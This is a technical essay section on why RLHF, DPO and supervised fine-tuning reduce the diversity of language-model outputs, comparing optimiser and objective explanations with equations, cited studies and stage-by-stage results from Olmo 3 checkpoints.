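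Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain PPO's loss of variety across posts. This is right if it means that mild selection by the same scores does not cause the loss. But the optimum that PPO was approaching could still have been narrow enough to explain the whole loss. In that case, PPO would have lost variety because it moved towards that optimum, and a better optimiser would have lost more.

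The control works much better when many responses have exactly equal scores. Suppose a model answers a question with correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 20% and a wrong answer 30%. If best-of-16 breaks ties at random, it gives A 71% of the time and B 29%, the same 5 to 2 ratio as in the original model. With a weak penalty, the exact optimum gives the same result. Any further shift towards A after reinforcement learning would then come from the optimiser.

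### How an optimiser can overshoot

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how such a shift can arise. They analyse a policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each outcome, trained by gradient ascent on the average reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average, then

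$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

The probabilities appear on the right because an outcome contributes to the updates only as often as the policy samples it. In the example with answers A and B, both correct answers beat the average reward by 0.3. A's logit therefore rises at a rate of 0.15 and B's at only 0.06, although the answers are equally good. The gap between their logits keeps growing, but more slowly as the wrong answer becomes rarer and the average reward approaches theirs. According to the equation, by the time the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, A has about 90% and B about 9%, a ratio of 10 to 1 instead of 5 to 2.

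Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, whatever the algorithm or regularisation, but their theorem does not support so broad a claim because its objective has no KL term. With a KL penalty, exact gradient ascent on the same simple policy would eventually bring the ratio back to 5 to 2. But a weak penalty acts slowly, so a run that ends early could still stop well above that ratio.

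The effect also depends on the type of gradient. According to the paper's abstract, the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes in proportion to their difference in reward. This differs from the theorem, but it would be true of a natural gradient, which corrects for how often the policy samples each outcome. Two equally good answers would then keep their original probability ratio. The effect therefore comes from the optimiser at least as much as from the objective.

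To test the mechanism, Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two end points that earned the same reward. Thirty-five paths led to one and seven to the other. They trained a policity with GRPO and an entropy bonus. The policy found both end points early in training, but by the end it went to the one with more paths nearly 100% of the time. Choosing evenly among the 42 paths would have led there only 83% of the time, so the number of paths does not fully explain the preference.

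Their remedy is to divide each reward by the fraction of the current batch that has the same outcome. If 12 of 16 samples reach one end point and 4 reach the other, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for the first group and 4 for the second. With this change, the policy kept visiting both end points at similar rates.

They also trained Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, on puzzles with several valid solutions. The table gives the share of valid solutions found in each trained model's samples.

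| | GRPO | GRPO with rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the results table has no row for the model before training, so we can't tell whether GRPO reduced the number of solutions the model could find or the model never found many. The gains don't show that GRPO missed its own optimum either, because rescaling the rewards also changes the optimum.

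It is unclear how much of this applies to Kirk and colleagues' summaries. Sinha and colleagues say that their correction does not directly apply to PPO with a learned value function, which Kirk and colleagues used. Free text also makes it hard to define an outcome. If all sixteen summaries in a batch differ by a few words, each appears once, and rescaling multiplies every reward by 16. The method would need a way to recognise summaries that are effectively the same.

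GX-Chen and colleagues' simplest language-model experiment is better evidence of overshooting, although they use it to support their argument about the optimum. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of $\beta$ and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two answers. In most, that answer was 1, which the starting model preferred.

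But under their own formula, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Ending on 1 alone fits that only if the starting model almost never answered 2. The runs that ended on 2 don't fit at all, because the optimum can't reverse the starting model's preference between equally rewarded answers at any value of $\beta$. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking would have kept both answers in their original proportions, so the optimiser must have caused at least some of the collapse.

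### Optima that a model may be unable to reach

Researchers also disagree about whether the KL divergence itself favours narrow policies. Maximising the RLHF objective minimises the divergence from the policy to the optimum, usually called the reverse KL. This divergence penalises a policy only lightly for leaving out some of the optimum's common responses. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this is why reinforcement learning loses diversity.

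GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens only when the policy cannot match the optimum. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks can fit only one of them, but a flexible enough model can represent both, and the divergence is lowest when it does. The dispute therefore depends on whether training can in practice bring a language model to the optimum.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out what happens if it can't. Suppose a program accepts or rejects each response, and two policies are within reach. One gives valid responses 97% of the time and is 1 nat from the starting model. The other has collapsed onto a few safe responses, so it is valid 99% of the time but 10 nats away. The objective is higher for the collapsed policy if

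$$0.99 - 10\beta > 0.97 - \beta,$$

which holds when $\beta$ is below about 0.002. The ideal policy, which gives every valid response in its original proportion, would beat both, but it is out of reach in this example. The paper treats collapse under a weak penalty as a qualitative prediction. In that case it would be hard to say whether the objective or the optimiser was at fault, because the optimiser finds the best policy available and the ideal optimum is still varied.

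### The penalty that lowered diversity

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA summarisation policies with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that both performance and per-input diversity fell as the KL penalty grew stronger. All the accounts above suggest the opposite, that a strong enough penalty should protect diversity.

The fall in performance is expected, because a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the weaker SFT model. The fall in diversity conflicts with the exact optimum, which approaches the SFT model as $\beta$ grows. In the bell-curve model with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum is 2 nats from the SFT model at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.5 nats away at $\beta = 1.0$. At $\beta = 1.0$ it is closer to the SFT model than best-of-4 is, so its summaries should be nearly as varied as the SFT model's.

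In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) limit how much diversity can change by proving that the average similarity of two responses, on any measure between 0 and 1, differs between two policies by at most the square root of their KL divergence. At 0.5 nats this allows a difference of 0.71, so the limit is too loose to settle the matter at $\beta = 1$. But in the bell-curve model the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\beta$, so the optimum's loss of diversity must approach zero as $\beta$ grows.

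The objective itself gives a more useful limit for a trained policy. If a policy scores higher on the penalised objective than the SFT model it started from, its gain in average reward must exceed $\beta$ times its divergence, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) < \frac{\text{gain in average reward}}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, a gain of 3 points in reward allows a divergence of less than 3 nats. If the SFT model gives each word of a thirty-word summary a probability of about one third, a policy that always writes that summary for a given post is about 33 nats from the SFT model. Unless its reward were at least 33 points higher, it would score worse than the SFT model on the training objective.

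Such a total collapse under a strong penalty would prove that the optimiser had failed. The LLaMA policies did not collapse that far, so Kirk and colleagues' result is evidence of such a failure, but not proof. As $\beta$ increases, the optimum's diversity can rise and fall before it settles at the SFT model's level. The $\beta$ needed to reach that level depends on the spread of the reward model's scores. If that spread was several points, a $\beta$ of 1.0 may still have been a weak penalty.

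PPO could also have failed here for reasons that don't apply to it in general. Settings that work well at $\beta = 0.05$ may work badly at $\beta = 1$, because the penalty then makes up much more of the signal that PPO learns from. A policy can reduce the penalty on a sampled summary by writing text to which the SFT model gives high probability. The penalty also rises as the policy itself gives that text more probability, and exact optimisation balances the two effects. If noisy updates captured the first effect better than the second, the policy would drift towards bland, similar summaries. That would lower both performance and diversity, as in the experiment, but the four policies can't confirm this conjecture.

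### Supervised training as another cause

The text-davinci-002 episode showed that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning. In supervised training, too, the collapse could come from a narrow target, here the distribution of the training examples, or from a poor fit to that target.

Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by the probability of a collision, in which two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. They divide the model's collision probability by that of the distribution the examples came from. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means it varies too much.

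Training on limited data can cause either error. Suppose people answer a survey question "yes" half the time, so two random answers match with probability 0.5. A model that learns 60% or 40%, depending on which people happen to be in its training data, has the right proportion on average, but in both cases its answers match with probability 0.52, a ratio of 1.04, so the model is not varied enough. Now suppose 90% of people say "yes" and the model starts at 50%. If training stops at 70%, its answers match with probability 0.58 instead of 0.82, so the model is too varied.

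Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on real survey answers. Before this training, three of the four had typical collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough examples, all four reached ratios close to 1. On programming problems, where the measure was the structural similarity of two programs, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

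Supervised training therefore has no built-in tendency to collapse. With enough data, it reproduces the variety of its examples, whether high or low. If the examples come from one or two other language models, a model that learns them well can lose most of its variety.

### Diversity after each stage of Olmo 3

That seems to have happened in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints after every stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, by sampling 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics and creative writing.

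Earlier studies disagreed about which training stage causes the loss of diversity. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues traced it to the reward step in creative tasks in 2024, while other researchers attributed it to DPO in storytelling and to SFT in reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as much as the method. They used Olmo 3 to compare models that went through the same kinds of stage with different data.

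The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, on the Sentence-BERT measure.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Think models learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples, all written by two other models. Instruct started from the Think model after SFT and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources. This second round of SFT recovered much of the lost variety, which fits Skobelev and colleagues' finding that a model's diversity moves towards that of its training examples.

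DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think having little left to lose, but that explains only part of the difference, because DPO also removed a larger share of Instruct's remaining variety (about 37%) than of Think's (about 11%). DPO also used different preference data for each model, so the comparison can't show whether DPO behaves differently on a model that has already narrowed or whether Instruct's preference data was narrower.

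The reinforcement-learning stage raised Think's semantic diversity on most tasks, mainly in programming and summarisation. The gain was small, and the wording became more uniform on nearly all tasks, but the gain still counts against the claim that reinforcement learning always reduces diversity. On school mathematics problems, the same stage lowered Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

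This reinforcement learning differed from that in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. It used a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. When all correct answers earn the same reward and there is no penalty, every policy that is always correct is optimal, however varied its answers are. With no single optimum to explain a loss of variety, the outcome depends on the starting model and the optimiser. Many of the 15 tasks also have no verifiable answer, so changes on those tasks are side effects of training on other problems.

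The RL-Zero models were trained from the base model without SFT or DPO. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but only 50% to 61% of their answers to the school mathematics problems were correct, compared with 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning may have preserved diversity here partly because it changed the models less.

Four of these models shared a starting point and a training method but had different rewards. The one trained to follow checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the one trained on programs that had to pass tests kept 88%. Best-of-n keeps the reward the same and changes how it is used. Comparing these models comes close to doing the reverse, although their training prompts also differed, and it suggests that the reward affects diversity even when the optimiser stays the same.

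### Adding selection to stage-by-stage comparisons

Measuring a model before and after each training stage shows when diversity is lost, but not why. Instruct lost 23% of the base model's diversity during DPO. This may be because people and automated judges prefer a narrow range of answers, or because DPO moves probability in ways that the preferences don't require. To find out, researchers could train a reward model on the same preference pairs, use it for best-of-n on the checkpoint from before DPO, and measure the diversity of the selected answers. A similar loss would suggest that the preferences are responsible. If diversity didn't fall, they would need to try stronger selection before attributing the loss to DPO, because choosing the best of sixteen samples favours high-reward answers only mildly.

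For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues came close to such a condition by measuring diversity among correct answers alone. Discarding a model's wrong answers is selection with a perfect scorer, and it changes no weights. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the lost diversity remained unexplained after this step, so nearly all of the loss came from making fewer mistakes. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, and in mathematics 57% to 64% did.

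The remaining loss covers all the stages together, because the comparison starts from the base model. A more specific comparison would use the same released checkpoints to compare Think's correct answers just before reinforcement learning with the final model's. It should use the same number of correct answers from each, because some diversity measures tend to rise with the number of responses.

Preference tasks have no perfect scorer, but researchers can sometimes estimate the optimum's diversity without training anything. They would draw summaries $y_1, \dots, y_m$ of one post from the SFT model at temperature 1, score them and give each a weight of $w_i = \exp(r(x,y_i)/\beta)$. If $d_{ij}$ is how much two summaries differ, the optimum's diversity is approximately

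$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, d_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j}.$$

This works only when the penalty is fairly strong. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a thousand summaries are equivalent to about 370 independent samples from the optimum at $\beta = 1$ and about 18 at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.05$, one summary would have nearly all the weight and the estimate would be useless.

Kirk and colleagues' result is hardest to explain at those two strong penalties. If the optimal policy's estimated diversity at $\beta = 1$ were close to the SFT model's, and the PPO policy's were well below it, the optimiser would be responsible for the difference. If the estimate were as low as the PPO policy's diversity, the reward model's scores would be spread widely enough to make the optimal policy narrow even under that penalty.
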